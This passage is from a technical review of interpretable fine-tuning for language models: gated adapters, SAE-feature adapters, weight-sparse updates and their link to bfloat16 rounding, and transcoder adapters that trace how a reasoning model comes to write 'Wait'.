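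They also removed directions one at a time. Removing a single direction from a query matrix in layer 30 lowered Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K by 14 points, about half of what the adapter had gained. For Llama, removing the most important direction lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, or 2 questions out of 256. So the behaviour was highly concentrated in Qwen but not, by this measure, in Llama. The strongest directions were all in late layers, partly because only four layers had adapters, all in the later part of the network.

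### Gates that start almost closed

A gate can also take the activation as input, so that its output depends on what a text contains instead of where it came from. *Learning When to Adapt* (Zindari, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DISeL, an adapter with this kind of gate, to reduce forgetting, the loss of existing abilities during fine-tuning.

They explain the problem with a simple linear model. Half the inputs come from the new task and need a correction Mx, where M here is a fixed matrix. The other half need no correction. If the two kinds of input have the same average size and spread in every direction (formally, the same second moments), the best fixed update is M/2, which is wrong for both. An update that can depend on the input does better by multiplying Mx by the probability that x belongs to the new task. When both kinds of input follow normal distributions with the same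 covariance, this probability is the sigmoid of a weighted sum of the inputs. The sigmoid, written σ, converts any number into one between 0 and 1. DISeL therefore computes its gates as

g = σ(W_g x + b_g)

In the larger experiments, each entry of b_g starts at −3, which gives gates of about 0.05. The adapter begins nearly switched off, and training opens a gate only where doing so reduces the error on the new task. But training uses only examples from that task, so it does not directly train the gates to stay closed on other text.

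Zindari and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on mathematics and Mistral 7B on programming, at ranks from 16 to 256. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on 14 unrelated benchmarks. With DISeL, Llama scored around 60 per cent on GSM8K and averaged about 63.3 per cent on the unrelated benchmarks, just below the base model. Mistral solved more than 70 per cent of a set of programming problems and stayed within a fraction of a point of its base model on the unrelated benchmarks. Ordinary LoRA did about as well at low ranks. It lowered Llama's average on the unrelated benchmarks by only about one point at rank 16, but by roughly five at the largest ranks. AdaLoRA, which prunes directions during training, caused as little forgetting as DISeL but reached only 40 to 50 per cent on the new tasks.

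The gates should explain this result by opening on the new task and staying closed on other text. The table gives their average values in rank-32 adapters.

| Adapter | Text | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mathematics | Mathematics | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| | Code | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| | General | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Mistral, programming | Code | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
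| | Mathematics | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| | General | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The Llama gates follow the expected order, although on general text they are still about half as open as on mathematics. The test inputs also differed in format as well as subject. The mathematics problems used the same instruction template as the training data, and Zindari and colleagues averaged the gates over the answers only. For general text, they used raw Wikipedia passages and averaged the gates over every token. The gates might therefore be responding partly to the template, which could be checked by putting Wikipedia passages into it.

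Mistral is a bigger problem for the explanation. Its gates are almost as open on general text as on code, particularly in the late layers, yet it forgot very little. Averages can hide differences between individual gates, and Zindari and colleagues did find the most fully open gates on code. Still, the gates may protect the base model partly by making the whole update smaller, whatever the input. Replacing each gate with its average value would test this. If forgetting stayed low with constant gates, selective gates would not be needed to limit it.

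The gates were also more open in the MLP than in attention, especially on the gate and up matrices. This agrees with the ablations by Ward and colleagues, where the MLP part of their reasoning adapter mattered most. However, an open gate can still have little effect, because it may multiply a latent close to zero or a short write direction. DISeL has no penalty to keep the directions at a standard length.

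The gates also don't guarantee that the individual pieces are well defined. In the simple linear model, the ideal gate is the same for every piece, so G is a single number times the identity matrix. Mixing the pieces leaves such a matrix unchanged, so they can be mixed as freely as they could without gates. DISeL's pieces become identifiable only to the extent that their gates differ from one another after training.

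### What overriding the parts can prove

To show that a gated part causes a behaviour, researchers have to override it. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) does this with a related design that doesn't change the model's internal activations. The adapter reads gated "concept" values from several layers, and a classifier predicts from those values only. On a task of recognising emotions in text, setting the ten values that most supported a label to zero lowered the label's probability by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 0.1 points when ten random values were removed.

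The large contrast is partly guaranteed, because Ranjbar and colleagues chose the ten values by calculating how much each one added to the label's score, so removing them was almost certain to lower it. A comparison adapter, trained without the penalties meant to produce distinct concepts, showed an even larger drop of 37 points. The test shows that the classifier relies on these values but, as Ranjbar and colleagues stress, not that each value is a clean concept.

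### Adapters that act on the features of an existing SAE

All the adapters so far learn their own directions, which someone then has to interpret. An adapter can instead take its directions from a trained SAE, whose features already have labels, and learn only how much to change each feature. The simplest version learns one multiplier sᵢ for each feature. If the feature has strength fᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, the adapter adds (sᵢ − 1)fᵢdᵢ to the activation. It can strengthen or weaken a feature that is present but cannot introduce one that is absent.

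Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, trained a more flexible version, FSRL. At one layer, it uses the activation to compute a positive or negative amount for every SAE feature, sets small amounts to zero, and adds the rest along the features' decoder directions. For the next weight matrix, this has the same effect as a low-rank update whose rank is at most the number of features changed at that token. FSRL adds to the original activation instead of replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction, which would make the model worse at predicting text. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced that degradation by 30 to 55 per cent by training a LoRA to adapt the model to a fixed SAE. *DSPA* (2026) uses no trained adapter and chooses which features to change based on those active in the prompt.

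Ferrao and colleagues trained their adapter on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. They wanted to know whether this made two Gemma-2 chat models favour substance or presentation. A language model sorted the SAE's features by their labels, identifying "alignment" features, such as those for honesty and safety, and "style" features, such as those for lists and punctuation. The language model's sorting agreed moderately with human sorting. With the adapter, the share of active features that were style features rose by 155 per cent in the smaller chat model and 256 per cent in the larger one, while the share that were alignment features fell by roughly half.

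These figures measure only how often the adapter uses each kind of feature, so Ferrao and colleagues switched each kind off to test whether it matters. The table gives the training loss, which is lower when the model better distinguishes preferred from rejected answers.

| Condition | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
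| Style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both switched off | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

They divide each increase in loss by the number of features in the category and conclude that a style feature matters 37 times as much as an alignment feature in the smaller model and nearly 6 times as much in the larger. But most features in a category are inactive at any given token. If the reported shares describe the adapter's own output, the larger model's adapter changes about 24 style features and 5 alignment features per token, and the increase in loss per active feature is slightly greater for alignment than for style. In the smaller model, a style feature still matters more than ten times as much by this count, so the conclusion is much better supported there.

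Switching off the style features in the finished 9B adapter raised the loss to 3.21, but a new adapter trained without them reached 2.62, almost as low as the original (last row of the table). The original adapter relied on style features, but an adapter can fit the preference data almost as well without them.

FSRL is also a poor guide to what full fine-tuning does with the same objective, at least in the larger model. A fully fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B had a similar loss of 2.74 and solved 78 per cent of GSM8K problems, slightly more than before fine-tuning. With the FSRL adapter, the model solved none. Its win rate in a test of open-ended answers also fell from 35 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and many of its answers were incoherent. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the SAE features useful for satisfying the preferences are entangled with those needed for mathematics. An adapter confined to an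 existing dictionary can only express what it learns in that dictionary's features. If fitting the training data requires something the dictionary lacks, the adapter has to substitute existing features, and the labels describe those instead of what was missing.

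## Adapters that change only a few weights

Unlike FSRL, weight-sparse fine-tuning needs no dictionary, because it works directly with the model's own weights. The fine-tuned matrix is W₀ + S, where almost all the entries of S are zero. The nonzero entries show which weights changed and by how much.

Suppose the weight change S has the rows (0, 0, 2, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Only 4 of its 16 entries are nonzero, and it turns an input (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) into (2x₃, x₁, 3x₄, x₂). S can produce any output given the right input, so it has full rank, 4. A rank-1 adapter for the same matrix has eight trainable numbers, but its outputs all lie on one line. LoRA latents are also arbitrary, because different factors A and B can give the same weight change. S has no such factors, so its entries are not arbitrary in this way.

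### Lottery tickets and RIGSA

The difficulty is choosing which weights may change. In 2022, Ansell and colleagues proposed lottery-ticket sparse fine-tuning, which has two stages as Retault and Berreby describe it. The first stage fine-tunes the whole model, identifies the weights that moved most and resets every weight to its original value. The second trains the model again, updating only the identified weights. The name comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large, randomly initialised network contains small subnetworks that could have reached the same accuracy if trained alone.

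Retault and Berreby point out that S starts at zero in this method, so none of its entries can start with a favourable value. In their own method, RIGSA, S starts with random values and the model uses W₀ + αS. The gate α is a single learned number that starts at 10⁻⁶ and does not depend on the input, unlike the gates in DISeL. After each round of training, RIGSA discards the entries of S whose sign has flipped, along with the smallest fifth of the rest. It then resets the surviving entries to their initial values and trains again. After five rounds of pruning, only 3.46 per cent of the entries remained, whereas dropping a fifth each time without the sign rule would have left about a third. The remaining entries still amount to about 55 million weights in SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, the small model they used.

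The task was to recognise handwritten digits from images written out as text, with 28 rows of 28 numerals giving the brightness of each pixel. Before training, the model did no better than guessing. The unpruned update reached 99.05 per cent accuracy and the sparse one 98.37 per cent. QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on a base model compressed to 4 bits per weight, reached 99.46 per cent at rank 16, after four passes through the data instead of one per round.

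RIGSA appeared to cause less forgetting than QLoRA. The original model solved 43.7 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 40.7 per cent after the unpruned RIGSA update and 45.1 per cent after a partly pruned one. That increase is only 18 questions out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. For QLoRA, compressing the model had already cut the score to 19.9 per cent before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then lowered it to 14.2 per cent at rank 16 and 11.1 per cent at rank 1. Because of the compression, this is a poor comparison between sparse and low-rank updates, and Retault and Berreby recommend repeating it with an uncompressed LoRA.

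As a control, an adapter that trained a randomly chosen 3.46 per cent of the weights learned the digits almost as well as RIGSA and forgot roughly as little. If almost any set of that size works, the particular set RIGSA selects is weak evidence of what the task required.

### Sparse updates without a constraint

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour answers that earn a higher reward or that people prefer. Although training could change every weight, it left 68.5 to 96 per cent of them unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

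These nearly full-rank updates were spread across almost all layers and matrices. A sparse update can also still change many weights. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 per cent of the 671 billion weights were unchanged, but more than 90 billion changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues then trained pairs of models and measured what share of the weights changed in one run was also changed in the other. Each pair has two figures because the runs could change different numbers of weights.

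| Difference between the runs | Share of run 1's changes also in run 2 (chance) | Share of run 2's changes also in run 1 (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Training data | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

The overlap is well above chance, but even when only the seed differs, about 40 per cent of the changed weights are different.

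Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models scored slightly higher on average than the original ones, and 94.0 and 90.5 per cent of their weights matched the originals to within 10⁻⁵. They take this as evidence that the small subnetwork accounts for essentially all the learning. However, most of the agreement is guaranteed, because the frozen weights had not changed in the first run either.

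### How much of the sparsity is rounding

Models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a low-precision 16-bit format. A stored weight w can change only in steps of about |w|/128, so rounding erases any change smaller than about |w|/256. For a weight of 0.02, this threshold is about 0.00008. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical training step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so changing the stored value would take roughly 25 steps in the same direction. Training software often keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights in which these small steps can add up.

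In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99 per cent of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, but about 99 per cent of the bfloat16 values don't change. They attribute this mainly to the learning rate, which typically has to be lower in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning to keep training stable. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the changes in several number formats during reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

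| Number format | Weights changed per step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| FP16 (16-bit, more precise than bfloat16) | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 0.07% |

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran the most direct test in *RL's Razor*. They repeated their reinforcement learning with 32-bit weights, and the models performed identically even though the updates were not sparse. The new behaviour therefore didn't depend on leaving most weights unchanged.

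Mukherjee and colleagues also overstated the share of unchanged weights by counting differences below 10⁻⁵ as no change. When they lowered this tolerance to 10⁻⁸, the unchanged share in their sparsest case fell from 96.0 to 71.8 per cent. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test equivalent to exact equality in bfloat16. They found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning does therefore leave more of the stored weights unchanged, though the gap varies a lot between models.

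Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding only exaggerates a real bias towards changing certain weights. They compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. For each pair of models, they looked at the weights in one layer's query matrix that either model had changed. On average, both models had changed 58 per cent of these weights, against 43 per cent expected by chance. Training tended to change small weights and leave the weights that dominate a low-rank approximation of the matrix unchanged. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rotated some attention matrices without altering what the model computed. The overlap with the weights changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere, which they take as evidence that the pretrained model's structure steers the updates.

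Rounding might explain much of this too. Small weights have finer rounding steps, so small changes to them are more likely to survive. All the runs began with the same small weights, so their changes should overlap somewhat more than chance even if training doesn't favor particular weights. Rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are small, so the rotation experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. A better control would compare each changed weight with unchanged weights of similar size, or rank the changes in the 32-bit copies.

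The stored sparsity is still real, because if a developer releases a model in bfloat16, the list of changed weights is a complete record of how it differs from the stored base model. But the changes hidden by rounding matter during training. According to *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026), the rounded copy that generates the practice answers reflects the state of the 32-bit weights 50 to 150 steps earlier.

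### Whether the choice of weights matters

RIGSA's random control suggests that the number of trainable weights matters more than which ones they are. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, tested this in LoRA. They froze the random matrix A and trained only a small, fixed number of entries in B, chosen either at random or by gradient. To choose by gradient, they averaged each entry's gradient over a few dozen examples, using the untrained adapter, and picked the entries with the largest absolute averages. This favours entries whose gradients have the same sign across examples, because gradients with opposite signs cancel out. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

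| Model, training and test | Entries trained | Before training | Random entries | Chosen entries | Whole adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised, seven benchmarks | 50,000 | 53.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement, GSM8K | 10,000 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement, MATH500 | 50,000 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, reinforcement, MATH500 | 50,000 | 43.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 50.8 |

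The choice of entries hardly matters in supervised training, but it largely determines the result in reinforcement learning on the Qwen base models. Sehanobish and Lovering attribute this to how consistent the gradients are. For the smallest Qwen, gradients at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 in supervised training and 0.04 in reinforcement learning. Almost any entry can make steady progress when the gradients point in similar directions, but otherwise most entries move back and forth, and only the few with a consistent gradient make progress. This cancelling may also partly explain why reinforcement learning leaves so many bfloat16 weights unchanged.

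The last row of the table is an exception, since random entries achieved most of the gain on a model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. Changing only 10,000 numbers also raised the smallest Qwen's score from 9.5 to 64.2 per cent. The most likely explanation, as with the rank-1 reasoning adapter, is that the model already had most of the ability.

For supervised training, Ilin, Zmushko and Richtárik (2026), in *Super-Tuning*, provide further evidence that the choice of which weights to train need not reflect the task. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on arithmetic by training a subset of its original weights, equal in number to the trainable parameters of a rank-8 LoRA. Average accuracy was 76.3 per cent for the weights with the largest gradients, 77.8 per cent for a random set, and 79.0 per cent for the smallest weights in each matrix, compared with 73.2 per cent for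 LoRA. Each result comes from a single seed, so the order could change. But a list of a model's smallest weights contains no information about arithmetic, and training them worked at least as well as training the largest-gradient weights, which were selected for the task.

### What a list of changed weights explains

A list of changed weights shows where fine-tuning changed the model, which narrows the search for an explanation. Explaining the change also requires knowing what each weight connects. In the small example, the entry 2 in the first row adds twice the third input coordinate to the first output coordinate. As with a dense update, these coordinates may not mean anything to a person, because a language model usually spreads a concept over many coordinates.

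The list of changed weights also depends on the coordinates used to write the base model's weights. Suppose the example matrix produces an attention head's values. If we rotate its first two output coordinates by 45 degrees and undo the rotation in the next matrix, the model computes exactly what it did before. But the first two rows of S become roughly (−0.7, 0, 1.4, 0) and (0.7, 0, 1.4, 0), so the list has six changed weights instead of four. MLP neurons are better defined, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which generally rules out this kind of rotation.

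Sehanobish and Lovering's results show the same dependence in LoRA. The entries their selection procedure chose overlapped by 95 per cent across different samples of the data, but the procedure chose different entries when A started from other random values. Each entry of B multiplies one adapter latent, and changing A changes how that latent is computed from the input. Across seeds, the chosen entries still fell in the same layers and types of matrix, mostly the attention value and output matrices and the MLP's down-projection.

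Existing studies show partial stability across seeds, but none shows that a list of changed weights in a fine-tuned language model is readable. The closest evidence concerns whole models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single MLP weights to zero, found the text where this most affected the model's predictions, and had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. They then tested each rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25 per cent. For example, one weight mattered around words such as "called" and "shouted".

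In two small models trained to be sparse, between 10 and 15 per cent of the nonzero weights passed reliably. In two ordinary dense models, 1.5 and 0.4 per cent passed. This is discouraging for sparse fine-tuning, because adding a sparse S to a dense W₀ still gives a dense model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits about 16 times smaller than those in comparable dense models, but there too the whole model was sparse. The same test could work on a fine-tune if researchers returned each changed weight to its original value instead of setting it to zero.

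Sparse updates are easier to interpret when the weights already have known meanings. In *Robust and Interpretable Adaptation of Equivariant Materials Foundation Models via Sparsity-promoting Fine-tuning*, Cho, Yi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. Each weight they fine-tuned sets the strength of one interaction that the symmetries of physics allow. Changing between 0.5 and 3 per cent of the parameters matched or beat full fine-tuning, and for transition metals the changes strengthened the contributions associated with d orbitals. This makes chemical sense because partly filled d orbitals give these metals many of their characteristic properties.

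## A sparse adapter trained to imitate a finished fine-tune

The adapters described so far restrict the change while a model is learning, so unrestricted training might have found something else. Hu, Ward and colleagues instead start with a model that has already gone through full fine-tuning, then train a sparse adapter to reproduce what the fine-tuning did to its MLPs. The restriction can therefore affect only how well the adapter describes what the model learned, not the learning itself.

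### From transcoders to transcoder adapters

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a transcoder as a wider layer that imitates an MLP but uses only a few of its units at a time. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, so unlike an SAE, it models a computation and not just a representation.

A transcoder adapter imitates only the difference between two MLPs. For an input x, it computes

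a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

T(x) = W_dec a + b_dec

and training aims for

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_fine-tuned(x)

Each entry of a is the strength of one feature, which has a read direction in W_enc and a write direction in W_dec. Suppose the base MLP outputs (2, 1) on some token and the fine-tuned MLP outputs (2, 4). The adapter has to supply the difference, (0, 3), and a single feature with strength 1.5 and write direction (0, 2) can do this. Where the two MLPs agree, every feature can stay at zero.

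The difference is much easier to imitate than a whole MLP. Ordinary transcoders typically need 20 to 200 active features per layer, while these adapters need between 0.1 and 10. Replacing every MLP also greatly reduces accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models running entirely on cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also write to later layers, match the original model's top prediction on only about half of prompts. An adapter starts closer to its target because the base MLPs still do most of the computation, but it doesn't explain what those MLPs compute.

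Hu and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the first model on R1's written reasoning. Their adapters have 8,192 features in each of the 28 layers, or about 229,000 in total. Each adapter is large, with roughly 1.6 billion parameters, but the method limits how many features are active at once. The version they interpret averages 1.4 active features per layer for each token, or about 39 across the whole model.

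### What the training rewards

The researchers take the fine-tuned model and replace each MLP with the base model's MLP plus an adapter. They train only the adapters, and the rest of the model, including attention, keeps its fine-tuned weights.

One loss compares outputs. It is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. Many internal routes could lead to the same probabilities, so a second loss compares the residual stream after each layer, written ĥ in the replacement model and h in the original:

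‖ĥ − h‖² / ‖h‖²

Even a small squared error can do a lot of damage if later layers are sensitive to its direction. The bridging loss addresses this by switching models partway through. Either the replacement model computes the first k layers and the original model computes the rest, or the reverse. Both mixtures should predict the same next token as the original alone. The idea comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, where it connects a sparse model to a dense one. With 28 layers there are about 268 million ways to mix the two models, and this loss covers only those with a single switch. To save computation, each training step uses one randomly chosen k.

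The last loss encourages sparsity. It adds up the feature strengths, each multiplied by the length of that feature's write vector. Without this multiplication, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the write vectors to compensate.

Hu and colleagues also trained an adapter without the bridging loss. Its squared error stayed low, but its layers worked much less well when mixed with original ones, especially when they replaced the final part of the model. This is probably because the later adapter layers had learned to work with slightly wrong activations from the earlier ones. Such an adapter could reproduce the fine-tune as a whole without any one layer matching its counterpart, so we might learn little about layer 20 of the original by studying a feature in the adapter's layer 20. With the bridging loss, replacing some layers always disturbed the output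 less than replacing all of them, so the adapter did not rely on later layers to cancel the errors of earlier ones.

### How close the imitation is

The table shows how often each model's top prediction differed from the fine-tuned model's on 5 million tokens generated by the fine-tuned model. The hybrid is the fine-tuned model with the base model's MLPs and no adapter. To get the retrained MLPs, the researchers trained all the hybrid's MLP weights, without sparsity, to match the fine-tuned model's predictions. The last column gives the share of benchmark answers that broke down into repetition.

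| Model | Active features per layer | Different top prediction | Answers that broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 39.2% | – |
| Hybrid | – | 28.5% | 31.6% |
| Sparsest adapter | 0.1 | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Densest adapter | 10 | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Retrained MLPs | – | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuned model | – | 0% | 0.2% |

The densest adapter closes nearly all of the gap between the hybrid and the retrained MLPs, and even the sparsest closes three quarters of it. The retrained MLPs could in principle have reached zero, since the original MLPs are one solution. Hu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to their training data. They trained on 50,000 transcripts from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, whereas DeepSeek used 800,000 examples from R1.

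On four mathematics and science benchmarks, the adapters typically recovered 50 to 90 per cent of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. Their answers were about as long as the fine-tuned model's, from roughly 4,000 tokens on MATH500 to 13,000 on AIME'25, a newer set of 30 competition problems. The hybrid's answers averaged only about 1,200 tokens and showed little sign of reasoning. The retrained MLPs fell short of the original's accuracy by about as much as the adapters did, so the missing accuracy is probably due to the data too.

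Differences in data can't explain the breakdown rates in the last column, though, because the retrained MLPs learned from the same transcripts and rarely broke down. The adapter used for interpretation broke down in 8.3 per cent of answers, and in 17.7 per cent on AIME'25. Sparsity seems to make generation somewhat less stable over thousands of tokens, even when it does little harm at any single token.

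Part of the sparsest adapter's score could come from the constant vector b_dec in each layer, which has no feature or label. With 0.1 active features per layer, most layers add only this vector at most tokens. Other researchers have elicited reasoning from a model by training only such constants. Running the adapter with every feature off and the constants left in would show how much they contribute.

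### What the features respond to

Hu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini categorise 7,000 features, 250 from each layer, using the passages that most activated each feature and the tokens it made more likely. About 48 per cent appeared to concern general language, such as punctuation and common words. Another 37 per cent concerned technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only 8.6 per cent concerned behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as hesitating, checking a result or commenting on one's own thinking. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may have done more to increase the model's knowledge of technical subjects than to create mechanisms for reasoning.

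The survey is weak evidence for that. The adapter's training text was 71 per cent mathematics, 21 per cent code and 8 per cent science, so many of its features would respond to technical content whatever their function. A feature that activates on an equals sign might also help the model check its algebra. The instructions to GPT-5-mini also defined the reasoning category narrowly, assigning "therefore" to general language and "let x be" to mathematics, although both help structure a written argument.

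Counting features also gives each one the same weight, however large its effect. The comparison with neurons is more useful. The same judge placed about 3 per cent of MLP neurons in the reasoning category, both before and after fine-tuning, and was nearly three times as likely to place an adapter feature there. This suggests that the adapter picks out something specific to the fine-tune.

### How the model comes to write "Wait"

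The researchers studied one behaviour, hesitation, in much more detail. They began with a competition problem on which the model reasoned for about 1,100 tokens and correctly concluded that the answer was 70, but its most likely next word was "Wait".

To find out why, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram that estimates how much each input token and adapter feature contributed to a prediction. Influence could pass between these through the base model. Two groups of features stood out. Hesitation output features directly raise the probability of words like "Wait". Template features activate on the fixed formatting at the start of every conversation, such as the marker that opens the user's turn, and feed into the hesitation output features. Most of the remaining influence on the hesitation output features came straight from the input tokens through the base model.

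Neither the proposed answer, 70, nor any feature expressing doubt or checking the work contributed noticeably. The researchers saw similar graphs for hesitation in the middle of a solution and after a typo in the question. On this evidence, "Wait" doesn't necessarily mean that the fine-tune has taught the model to detect a possible mistake. But the graph doesn't break down the base model's computation, so the base model could still represent something like doubt, and the new features could be responding to it.

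Earlier work gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, ran the same reasoning transcripts through Llama-3.1-8B and a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. For each model, they computed a direction by averaging the activations shortly before the text backtracked and subtracting the overall average. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and adding either one made the fine-tuned model backtrack. Neither had this effect on the base model, so fine-tuning had apparently given an existing direction a new use. It is unclear what the direction represents, because it is present in much of the text and does not reliably predict backtracking. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, compared the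 same two models with crosscoders, which learn one set of features for both, and found a small set of features that make "wait" more or less likely.

Hu and colleagues then used fixed rules to find both groups of features throughout the adapter. A feature counted as a hesitation output feature if "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" was among the ten tokens it promoted most, which gave 4,812 features. It counted as a template feature if at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations fell at one fixed position in the template, which gave 811. Together they make up about 2.4 per cent of the adapter. They removed these features from the adapter, or added only these features to the hybrid, and counted how often the model wrote "wait".

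| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Without output features | 1.5 |
| Without either group | 0.5 |
| Hybrid | About 0 |
| Hybrid with template features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with output features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 8.2 |

The researchers acknowledge that the first drop is unsurprising, because they had chosen output features that promote words of this kind. The template features are more interesting because they do almost nothing on their own, but adding them to the output features raises the rate from 1.5 to 8.2. This confirms a connection the researchers had first seen in the graph. Adding or removing these 5,623 features had a larger effect than adding or removing as many as 50,000 random ones.

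The researchers call the two groups of features necessary and sufficient for hesitation. That is loosely fair, since removing them nearly stops hesitation and adding them produces it. But the groups would fail the stricter tests that Masiak and colleagues used for backdoors, because some hesitation remains without them, and with them alone the model writes "wait" about 1.5 times as often as it does with the full adapter. Adding another 5,000 features that activate just before hesitation brought the rate back to normal, perhaps by giving the model other ways to continue.

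### Shorter answers, and a check in the original model

Removing both groups cut the length of answers by more than half on every benchmark. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the average fell from 7,200 tokens to 3,200. Accuracy did not change on AMC23, MATH500 or GPQA-Diamond, but it fell from 26 to 20 per cent on AIME'25, which has the hardest mathematics problems. Much of the hesitation therefore seems unnecessary on easier problems, though some may help on difficult ones.

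These results all come from the imitation. The original model has no adapter features to remove, so the researchers tested it by adding an adapter with the same 5,623 features, keeping their read directions but reversing their write directions. If the original MLPs produce the same contributions as these features, the reversed features should cancel them.

Full-strength cancellation made the original model's answers incoherent. At half strength, the answers became shorter, and accuracy fell slightly more than it had in the imitation. The researchers suspect that full-strength cancellation failed because it altered the activations that the features take as input. Another possible cause is that the features match the original's contributions only roughly, so reversing them adds a large error.

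The partial success is still some evidence, because it is hard to explain as general damage to the model. Ward, Lin and colleagues found that adding random noise to their fine-tuned Llama made it write "Wait" more often, whereas this change shortened the answers. Reversing an equal number of random features in the original Qwen model would be a more direct control.

### What the adapter leaves out

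Since the replacement model keeps the fine-tuned attention, the adapter can't explain anything that changed there. The attention changes, together with smaller changes elsewhere outside the MLPs, reduce disagreement from 39.2 per cent in the base model to 28.5 per cent in the hybrid. The hybrid's poor benchmark scores show that these changes don't produce reasoning by themselves, but the new MLPs may also need the new attention to produce it.

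The reverse swap suggests that they couldn't. In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) moved parts of DeepSeek's reasoning models into the corresponding base models. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the new MLPs made the model produce nonsense and score zero on AIME'24. The new attention output matrices, which write the result of attention to the residual stream, raised the score from 2 to 6 out of 30 problems, one short of the full reasoning model. At 7 billion parameters, the new MLPs again made the model worse, while the new attention output matrices made its answers longer but no more accurate. Each set of new weights apparently depends on the others, so it makes little sense to say that reasoning is located in the MLPs.

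It is also unclear which attention changes matter. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for attention heads that took part in reasoning only after fine-tuning. When they switched off a few of these heads in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model that Hu and colleagues imitated, accuracy rose from 40 to 53 per cent on AIME'24 but fell from 82 to 78 per cent on another set of competition problems.

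Another limit is that the adapter learned to match the fine-tuned model only on mathematics, code and science, in transcripts of fewer than 10,000 tokens. If DeepSeek's training also changed how the model handles ordinary conversation, the adapter was not trained to reproduce that change, and a survey of its features would miss it.

### A good imitation may still compute differently

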